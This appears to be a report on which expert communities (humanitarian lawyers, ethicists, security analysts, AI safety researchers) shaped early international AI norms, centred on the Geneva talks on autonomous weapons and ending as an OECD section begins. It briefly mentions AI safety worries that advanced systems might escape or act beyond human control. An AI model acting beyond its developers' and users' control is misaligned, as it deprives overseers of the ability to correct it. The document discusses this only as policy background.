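# Which Expert Communities Shaped Early International AI Governance Norms

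## How experts shape international norms, and how to tell

An international norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states or companies, whether or not it is legally binding. States agreed their first norms on artificial intelligence (AI) between about 2012 and 2024. Most of these are soft law, meaning governments have promised to follow them without taking on a legal duty. Many lawyers, economists, philosophers, military analysts and computer scientists outside government worked on the texts. They wrote draft principles, sat on advisory panels, briefed diplomats and sometimes joined national delegations.

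How much each group mattered is still unclear. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found little systematic knowledge about which interests had influenced global AI rules, though there were many rules to study. They drew on an inventory by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, which listed 166 AI initiatives by international organisations from 2015 to 2021 and 154 by national authorities.

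It is hard to tell which experts shaped a norm, mainly because several groups can claim the same text. For example, humanitarian lawyers can trace the common commitment that humans should oversee AI systems to the rules on who answers for an attack, ethicists to human dignity, engineers to ordinary safety practice, and AI safety researchers to the worry that an advanced system might escape human control. All of these histories may be true, but none of them shows what persuaded the diplomats. Funders and critics may also exaggerate a group's influence, funders because they like to see that their money changed policy, and critics because they want to warn against the group's power.

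This report compares nine cases: the Geneva talks on human control over weapons, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI ethics recommendation of the UN agency UNESCO, the rules defence officials wrote for military AI, the 2022 US export controls on AI chips, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, the computing power thresholds in US and EU rules, the safety commitments AI companies made in 2023 and 2024, and the scientific assessments that began with the International AI Safety Report. The tools for comparing them predate the AI debates and come from research on arms control, pollution and the laws of war.

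### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described a kind of group that he called an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. The members can come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

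- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem and which policies would therefore change it;
- tests of validity, their own criteria for weighing evidence in the field;
- a policy enterprise, a common set of practices aimed at a set of problems, in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

A group must have all four features to be an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but no particular cause, though Haas allowed that Keynesian economists working towards a definite set of projects could qualify. An interest group has a cause but lacks the shared causal beliefs. Haas proposed to distinguish epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an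 interest group would carry on. A study of whaling management in the same issue separates whale scientists in this way from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against them.

Governments turn to such a group when they do not know what their own interests require. Haas meant uncertainty about physical or social processes that only specialists can describe, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, rather than ordinary doubt about a rival's intentions. Habit usually keeps officials from asking for help until there is a crisis or shock, which experts sometimes cause themselves with a finding that makes the news. For a while afterwards, leaders cannot easily tell who their allies are or which policy would keep them in power, so the usual political calculations give little guidance.

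Experts can narrow politicians' choices by showing which options will not work. Haas quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the definition of the alternatives "is the supreme instrument of power." Experts' influence lasts longest when members of their community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they keep advising after the crisis has passed.

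The example closest to AI is nuclear arms control. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating the shared understanding on which arms control rests. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on theories and abstract models to predict what such a war would be like and how to control it. Around 1960, a loose circle of strategists, physicists and economists, many of them at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, developed the counterintuitive theory that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. If one side can shield itself, the other side is less able to retaliate, so it builds more missiles, and in a crisis both have more reason to strike first. Two enemies could therefore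 share an interest in leaving their cities undefended, and could agree to do so.

The idea then spread as several members of the circle advised or joined the Kennedy administration after 1961 and others met Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. In Adler's account, the American government chose the strategists' ideas as the basis for its negotiating position, and Soviet officials came to accept the reasoning. The community formed within one country before its ideas spread abroad. Adler also described it as several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals.

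Cost is another possible explanation for the treaty. Missile defence was expensive and of doubtful effectiveness, and in 1969 the US Senate came within a vote of stopping the American system. Cost can explain why a government would stop building, but it explains less well why two rivals would bind themselves by treaty to stay vulnerable, as the strategists had already argued they should.

Some people in the AI field have read this history as a guide to action. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended Adler's article because the arms-control experts were "in many ways similar to the EA community". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it supplied many of the people who later worked on AI safety policy. A commenter linked to a published article that had already drawn lessons from Adler for military AI.

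Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had not developed much since 1992, and that most studies had looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases. A single case cannot show how often experts fail, and the case chosen is usually one in which they succeeded. Lawyers and officials fit Haas's original definition as well as scientists do, and all three groups were involved in the AI norms.

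### The life cycle of a norm

Haas's approach is strongest on how an idea reaches officials. The standard account of how a norm spreads from a few governments to the rest is the norm life cycle, from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It has three stages, each driven by different people and motives.

A norm first emerges because somebody promotes it. Finnemore and Sikkink call such people norm entrepreneurs, and their example is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the founding of the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs frame an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. A weapon that selects its own targets can be framed as a problem of humanitarian law, engineering reliability or military competition, and the frame that prevails determines which experts take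 part in the discussion. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and the organisation influences which norms gain support. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

If enough states accept the norm, a cascade follows, in which governments adopt it because others have. They do so to gain legitimacy, to conform or to win esteem, often without domestic pressure. Many norms never reach the last stage, when people take them for granted and stop arguing about them. Those that have include women's right to vote and immunity for medics in war, which few people now debate.

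Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade at no less than about a third of all states. Their figures come from two campaigns. After the first American women's rights convention, at Seneca Falls in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines had reached 60 states by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty by that December. Which states adopt a norm also matters. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support for the ban in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country that had never made or used them. The norm spread even though the United States did not join the treaty.

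The threshold of a third would now be about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members. It should be applied carefully to AI, because signing a statement of principles is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon. A norm that a UN body adopts by consensus also passes the threshold immediately, before any government has changed its behavior. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens and could not predict when it would. They distinguished a norm's existence from compliance with it, and looked for evidence of norms in how governments justify their actions. For example, American officials' explanations of why they still needed land mines in Korea were a sign that a norm against mines existed.

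They also collected hypotheses about which norms are likely to spread. One, from Margaret Keck and Sikkink, is that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and the chain from cause to effect is short. If that is right, a campaign against weapons that kill without human decision starts with an advantage over one about the possible behaviour of future AI models, because the argument linking those models to harm is longer.

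The life cycle makes the receiving states look rather passive. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asian regional politics, objected to this in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). He argued that local officials and thinkers select, prune and rework foreign norms to fit their existing beliefs, which he called localisation. His evidence was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Its members adopted cooperative security, which they could adapt to their habits of informal consultation, but rejected humanitarian intervention, which clashed with their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. Norm diffusion, the spread of a norm from one state or institution to others, therefore usually changes the norm, so experts' words can spread widely while governments attach new meanings to them.

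### Why influence is easy to overstate

One objection is that experts may win only when powerful states already agree. James Sebenius, a negotiation specialist, made an argument that leads towards this objection in his commentary for the 1992 special issue. States that share an understanding of a problem still have to bargain over how to divide the burdens and benefits. Experts are, in his terms, a coalition of believers that must gather enough allies to prevail, and knowledge is one of several assets in that contest. Haas conceded much of this. He wrote that the influence of expert networks depends strongly on the distribution of power among states, and he pointed to John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Haas can still claim that power often leaves the content of a policy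 open. A government can be determined to regulate something and have little idea what to regulate or how to measure it.

Governments may also pick the experts who suit them. Leaders often ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and they can blame the advisers if it fails. Because officials choose among many experts and recommendations, anyone who looks back from a finished text will find experts who recommended it. Haas knew of this problem and answered that experts politicians bring in for show sometimes end up changing the policy's direction. That does happen, but a researcher has to demonstrate it in each case by finding something the government did not want before the experts arrived. The word "expert" can also confuse matters, because at some international meetings the experts are civil servants with instructions from their governments.

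Advocates and companies also claim expertise. In AI they overlap heavily with the experts, since many of the people who know most about the strongest models work for the firms that sell them. Someone's employer alone does not show whether they are an expert or a lobbyist. In the ozone negotiations, scientists employed by a chemical company held to their findings against its immediate economic interest. Haas's test is whether people would withdraw if the evidence turned against them. This is hard to apply to AI because much of the argument concerns systems that did not exist when it began. Haas also observed that when specialists split into rival camps, officials tend to settle an issue more on its politics than on its technical merits. AI specialists have disagreed in public about which harms deserve attention first.

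Experts can be influential without being right. Haas stated that his approach concerns the political effect of advice and leaves open whether the advice was correct.

### Five communities and four questions

Five groups of experts appear again and again in the history of AI norms.

- Humanitarian lawyers specialise in the law of armed conflict, and their central institution is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of that law. They want people to remain responsible for every decision to use force.
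- Digital-economy officials work in ministries of industry, trade and communications and in the OECD's secretariat. They favour common principles that keep the public's trust in new technology and that each government can apply in its own way, without splitting the market.
- Ethicists include philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists who study bias, privacy, dignity and human rights. They judge AI mainly by what it does to people already living with it, particularly people with little say in how others use it.
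- Defence and security analysts work in armed forces, ministries and think tanks, and study how AI changes the balance of power between states. Some of them want rules that prevent accidents and escalation, and some want to keep the technology away from rivals.
- AI safety researchers, together with their funders and policy staff, make up the AI safety community, whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and much of their money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025.

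Not all five groups are epistemic communities in Haas's strict sense. The humanitarian lawyers come close, since they share a body of law, ways of interpreting it and a clear aim. The digital-economy officials look more like a coalition of bureaucracies, and the security analysts study the same subject but don't share a policy position. The groups can also overlap. Open Philanthropy funded both security think tanks in Washington and AI safety research, so the same analyst may belong to two groups.

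Haas described how to test a claim of influence: identify the members of a community and their beliefs, trace what they did, show its effect on decision-makers at particular moments, find the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and consider other explanations. Together with Acharya's point about receivers and the objections above, his method comes down to four questions for each of the nine cases:

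1. Did the group and its idea exist before the official text?
2. By what route did the idea reach the text?
3. What did states change or strike out?
4. Could state interest, company interest or a shock such as ChatGPT explain the result without the experts?

Dated publications, speeches and testimony usually show whether experts proposed an idea before governments adopted it. They also show which groups formed around a norm after that point, when money and invitations were easier to get.

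The route by which experts influenced a text is harder to establish. Haas suggested looking for names that recur on delegation lists, and for the people who wrote the background reports and briefed the diplomats. Matching phrases are limited evidence, because an expert paper and an official text may both have borrowed from a third document. The best evidence is that a person with a known position drafted the text, or that a draft changed after that person's advice.

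The changes states made are often more informative than the words they kept. When negotiators turn "must" into "should" or add an exception for national security, they show where the experts' influence ended. Comparing drafts also helps distinguish traction from publicity. A concern gains traction when it changes an official text, budget, institution or rule, so a mention in a minister's speech is not enough.

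Testing rival explanations requires judging what governments would have done without the experts. Haas recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the years before, during and after its work. AI offers few clean comparisons of this kind because the same people often advised several governments at once. Timing can still rule out some explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public, on 30 November 2022, so an idea written down before then cannot have come from the alarm that followed. But that alarm may have led governments to adopt the idea in 2023, in which case the experts and the alarm each explain part of the result.

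## Human control over weapons: the Red Cross and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles on their own, and the ICRC counts the land mine as a crude example. In 2013 governments agreed to discuss whether newer autonomous weapons need separate rules. Most governments now accept that people must stay responsible for any use of force, but they disagree about whether that means controlling the weapon after launch and whether the requirement should be law.

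### Roboticists, campaigners and a phrase

The norm began with academics. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned about armed robots in the British press in 2007. Two years later he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with a physicist, Jürgen Altmann, and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Lawyers and political scientists joined later. The founders wanted governments to negotiate limits on military robots, and above all a ban on machines that kill without a human making the decision.

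They lacked an organisation that could carry the idea to diplomats. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which issues the rest take up, and for some time those organisations did not campaign against killer robots. That changed in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. A group of NGOs had already agreed in October to work together, and in April 2013 they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, with ICRAC as a member. Several of the organisers, including the Nobel laureate Jody Williams, had worked on the ban on land mines.

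The lasting phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British NGO named after the treaty rule that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the group asked for such control over individual attacks. This shifted the discussion from the machine, whose future abilities nobody could predict, to the person using it. In a 2016 briefing paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the researcher Heather Roff explained the idea through two situations that hardly anyone would accept. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. They placed meaningful control somewhere between the two and wanted governments to work out where.

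On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued a directive requiring weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials could hardly have written it in two days, so they probably took up the problem independently. A commander can show good judgment in launching a weapon and then have no way to call it back, which might satisfy the American requirement for judgment but not the British one for control. The directive also defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The ICRC now uses nearly the same definition, but the Defense Department's came first.

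Human rights officials raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the UN. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to halt testing and production of these weapons until they had agreed on a framework for them. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put the issue on their agenda. The CCW, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

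AI researchers joined the debate between the second and third of those meetings. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", so computer scientists had taken up Article 36's phrase in about two years. Their reasoning was closer to arms control than to humanitarian law. They argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, an arms race would make them cheap and put them on the black market, within reach of terrorists and warlords.

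The letter had little visible influence on the texts that diplomats wrote afterwards. The talks had begun before it, and the formal expert group, which came seventeen months after it, was the next step in that series. In 2019 states agreed to consider the risk that terrorists might acquire such weapons, but arms control officials raise that risk about most weapons, so the letter may not have been the source. The researchers' contribution to the campaign was publicity and the support of people who understood how to build the weapons it wanted to ban.

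### The Red Cross and the "critical functions"

The ICRC never joined the campaign, and it took longer to reach a position. In March 2014 it invited government experts from 21 states and 13 independent specialists to Geneva. In March 2016 it held a second meeting, on autonomy in the "critical functions" of weapons, which it defined as selecting and attacking targets. A simple mine therefore has autonomy in its critical functions, but a drone that flies itself and fires only when a person decides to does not.

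This definition changed what the diplomats could discuss. Campaigners were warning about fully autonomous weapons that did not yet exist, and governments could answer that they did not intend to build them. The ICRC's definition covered missile defences and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) that armed forces already used. The ICRC could therefore ask officers how they controlled those weapons, and build a legal argument on the answers.

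The International Committee of the Red Cross published a study on the ethics of autonomous weapons in 2018 and one on the technical aspects of human control in 2019. In May 2021 it asked governments for new binding rules. Until then it had urged them only to set limits. The rules it proposed would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, sets out the legal reasoning most fully. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. Whoever plans or carries out an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions. Those judgements depend on the circumstances at the time. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something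 that matches a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of tank, so the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. To stay within the law, that person must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. This is possible only if the number of possible outcomes is small, so the ICRC wants limits on the area, duration and scale of use and on the types of target.

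The judgement is easier for missiles and warships, which are military objectives by nature, than for houses or lorries, which become military objectives only through how someone uses them. A sensor profile captures such use badly. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection at once. The ICRC therefore concludes that no autonomous weapon should target people, which goes somewhat further than its legal argument alone. On a stretch of front line with no civilians for miles, for example, a commander could foresee almost every possible strike, and the law as the ICRC reads it would seem to call for tight restrictions rather than a ban. To support a ban, the ICRC adds ethical arguments, above all the objection to delegating decisions over life and death to a machine.

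The ICRC has also deliberately distanced itself from the campaign's broadest slogan. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), addressed to governments in June, stated that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC called this a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict others. In a working paper at the end of August, the ICRC (2026) listed what a binding instrument would still need, including the ban on targeting people directly and a rule that these weapons attack only objects that are military by nature.

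### What reached the Geneva texts

Outside experts have no vote in Geneva. Despite its name, the Group of Governmental Experts consists of diplomats, officers and legal advisers who speak on instructions. The ICRC and the campaign attend as observers, make statements and circulate papers. The ICRC also has an advantage because governments already treat it as an authority on the law under discussion. Its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed for new rules in October 2023 and August 2026.

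The group first agreed on a list of ten guiding principles in 2018, and states added an eleventh in 2019. They agreed that the existing law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons, that humans must remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that commanders must operate them within a responsible chain of human command and control. Other principles concern legal reviews of new weapons, theft and proliferation, not treating the machines as human, and not holding back civilian technology. The list contains no prohibition, and it does not include the phrase "meaningful human control" or describe human control with any other adjective. The principle added in 2019 instead refers to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life.

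A state that already had legal reviews and a chain of command could endorse all eleven of these principles without changing anything, and the United States and Russia both did. The principles are evidence that the humanitarian lawyers had set the terms of the discussion, since states measured every proposal against the law of armed conflict, but they are weak evidence that anyone had been persuaded of something new.

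Later texts moved closer to the ICRC's list. In its 2023 report, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operation, as the ICRC had proposed two years earlier. A 2023 decision, quoted by the CCW High Contracting Parties (2025), gave the group a mandate to work towards "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador who chaired the group kept a running draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control", and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate".

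At a consultation on that draft in January 2026, participants complained that it was missing wording on predictability and reliability that the group had agreed earlier, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament NGO Reaching Critical Will. The wording did not return as a prohibition. The group adopted its final elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them.

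| What the ICRC asked for | Guiding principles, 2019 | Elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law applies | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility stays with people | Yes | Yes |
| A definition based on selecting and attacking targets | No | Yes, for weapons that can kill |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | No | Yes, as ways of complying with existing law |
| Human ability to stop the weapon | No | Where feasible |
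| Ban on unpredictable weapons | No | No |
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No |

The agreed definition makes a significant exception for weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. The elements also include measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, which AI ethicists had studied for years in civilian settings.

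The row on limits is the strongest evidence that the ICRC influenced a text, because the idea is specific and the ICRC raised it first. But states may have been writing down what their forces already did. According to the ICRC's own paper, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. When the ICRC asked states to give up future options, such as using autonomous weapons against people, it got nothing.

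### The 2026 Review Conference

The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the parties met for the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. They had several proposals to consider. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the committee on the subject, had offered a compromise in October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

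| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Draft binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument, legal force undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

American officials argued that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that existing law was enough. It blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one.

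The last two days of drafting showed the limits of the treaty supporters' influence. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, followed the successive drafts and described them in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A majority had backed Schialer's binding protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which delegates could not explain, and after midnight the treaty's supporters gave up the promise of a protocol. At about two in the morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

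The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" summarized the ICRC's two-tier approach. The states that wanted the phrase could not keep it, even though they had already conceded that the instrument might not be binding.

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will draw up an instrument by consensus, without deciding its legal form in advance. The instrument will specify how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and how to implement that law. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, and for ten days in 2028. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Since the group adopts its report by consensus, any government that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation for one.

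Whether this counts as progress depends on the comparison. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, calling it a "significant step forward". Under the 2021 mandate, the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022), and under the 2023 mandate it was to formulate elements. The new mandate calls for the instrument itself, so the task has advanced each time, but there has been no progress on whether the instrument would be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Its statement also warned that AI systems can act beyond the control of the people who develop or use them, according to 日本時事新聞. AI safety researchers have long had this worry, and the ICRC now raises it alongside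 its arguments from the law of war. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, called the result "an empty agreement".

Campaigners, journalists and diplomats quoted very different figures for the number of states that wanted a treaty. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, put the number that had ever expressed general support for a binding instrument at 130, including some that are not parties to the CCW. Only 76 had asked for negotiations on the basis of the expert group's text, and 70 of those were parties, a little over half the membership. Halfway through the conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a total of 98. Jurist, a legal news service, described the same 98 more cautiously,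 as states supporting or open to negotiating one. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which a government could support without wanting the instrument to be binding. It is safest to say that between 70 and 98 states backed negotiations in the CCW, a majority on any count.

All of these figures exceed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of states, but no cascade into binding law has followed. One reason is that the opponents matter more than their number suggests. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the five votes against the October resolution, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the first resolution of this kind in 2023, so its position has hardened. Support for a binding instrument was also weaker among the 26 countries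 that spoke most at the expert group's March 2026 session than in the full list. Automated Decision Research counted 13 in favour, 8 that did not support one and 5 that had not declared a position.

### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer predicted this kind of trouble in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They were sympathetic critics, and Sauer was a member of ICRAC. They argued that the campaign borrowed a strategy from earlier successes, especially the bans on blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel mines, even though autonomous weapons are a different sort of problem.

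A treaty can describe a mine, and inspectors can count the stockpile and watch soldiers destroy it. Autonomy is harder to ban this way because it is a function that software can add to almost any weapon, and an armed drone may look the same whether or not it chooses its own targets. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also took from the campaign against mines the argument that the weapon kills indiscriminately. That will always be true of a mine, which cannot tell a soldier from a child, but it may be true of an autonomous weapon only until the sensors improve. After that, the argument starts to help people who defend the weapons. Rosert and Sauer recommended relying less on indiscriminate effects and more on human dignity, meaning that a machine should not decide to kill a person however accurate it is. They also wanted a rule that requires human control instead of a ban on a category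 of weapon.

The American paper of November 2026 supports them on one point, since it made exactly the claim that autonomy can protect civilians. The ICRC had already adopted part of the alternative, with a definition based on functions and a set of limits on use. But it still relies on the old precedents. In its June paper, it cited the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads.

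It is less clear that a better argument would have changed the result. The ban on weapons that target people relies on dignity more than any other part of the ICRC's proposal does, and it was left out of the September elements. The ban on unpredictable weapons was also left out, although the ICRC said it had wide support. Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations, and framing the weapons differently would not have changed that.

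The choice of forum matters at least as much. The land mine campaign succeeded after governments left the CCW, where consensus had produced only weak restrictions, and wrote a separate treaty in 1997 without the United States or Russia. In March 2026 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin of Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, and after November Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to negotiate them elsewhere. Such a treaty would bind only the states that join, though the mine ban shows that it can still stigmatise a weapon. But several European states have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, so it is a less encouraging precedent than it was when the campaign began.

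### Norms that armies make by using weapons

Rosert and Sauer assume that campaigners and governments arrive at norms through argument. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss questioned this in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). Most researchers on norms, they argued, start from publicly stated principles and study whether states adopt and obey them. But armed forces also develop a sense of what is appropriate while they design, test and operate weapons. Decisions that look technical, such as how many seconds an operator gets to cancel a shot, can together settle what "human control" means before diplomats define it, and a later treaty may only confirm the result.

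This claim was mostly theoretical in 2018. Bode and Tom Watts gathered evidence for it in *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, which have had automatic modes for decades. They found that operators often had too little time and information to do more than approve what the machine proposed. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft after misidentifying them. Governments treated cases like these as accidents or operator error, and the division of work between person and machine became normal without public debate about whether it was acceptable.

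The Geneva texts fit this account fairly well. No government proposed giving up missile defences, and the limits states agreed on resemble how they already use such systems. Governments that preferred voluntary rules could also write them outside Geneva, in the US-led Political Declaration on military AI and at the REAIM summits.

The ICRC, however, cites the same air defences as evidence for restrictions, because armed forces keep them away from civilians and under supervision. It fears that recent trends are weakening these practices. If existing use sets a norm, that norm could be fairly strict. Norms are also hard to tell from habits. Finnemore and Sikkink looked for norms in the reasons governments give for their conduct, but armed forces rarely explain in public why an operator gets ten seconds to decide rather than thirty.

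### Lawyers, campaigners and Haas's definition

The ICRC's lawyers meet most of Haas's conditions for an epistemic community. They share a body of law, a policy aim, the value of protecting people in war, and the causal belief that a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's strikes will end up breaking the law. Their position has developed from expert meetings to studies to a call for new law, as one would expect of specialists.

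The two bans differ on Haas's test of whether contrary evidence would make a group withdraw. If engineers showed that a weapon using machine learning behaved predictably, the ICRC would lose its reason for prohibiting it as unpredictable, and under the ICRC's definitions the weapon would move to the restricted tier. The objection to weapons that target people could remain whatever engineers showed, because much of it is moral.

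International lawyers as a whole do not form such a community. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman used the same body of law to argue that a ban would be a mistake and that states should adapt existing rules step by step. American and Russian government lawyers also consider existing law sufficient. These lawyers share a profession with the ICRC's staff but not its policy aim. Haas similarly described economists as sharing a profession but not necessarily a policy aim.

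The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is better described as an advocacy network. Its members, which include human rights, peace and faith groups, share a goal but support it for different reasons, and a technical finding would be unlikely to make them disband. ICRAC, a member of the campaign, comes closer to Haas's idea of an epistemic community, because its roboticists, physicists and philosophers had worked out a causal argument before the campaign existed. But roboticists did not all agree with ICRAC. At the CCW's first informal meeting in 2014, Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who thought that machines without fear or anger might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Officials who wanted to wait for the technology to develop could therefore cite a roboticist in support.

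Unlike the nuclear strategists Adler described, neither the ICRC nor the campaign had colleagues inside the government of a leading military power. The humanitarian lawyers found allies mainly in the governments of countries such as Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico. In Washington and Moscow, the officials who wrote the negotiating instructions had their own legal advisers.

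## The OECD AI Principles and how they spread

Digital-economy officials at the OECD in Paris agreed a general standard for AI in one year, while diplomats in Geneva argued over human control of weapons. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies (36 members in 2019, 38 now) that compares its members' economic policies and writes common standards for them. On 22 May 2019 its ministers adopted a Recommendation on artificial intelligence, the first AI standard agreed between governments.

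The Recommendation has ten points, usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Under five of them, everyone who develops or runs AI systems should use AI for inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be open about how their systems work, keep the systems robust, secure and safe, and take responsibility for the results. The other five are for governments, which should invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their rules, prepare workers and co-operate with one another. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but members expect the countries that sign one, known as adherents, to do their best to follow it.

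### From a G7 meeting to a Recommendation

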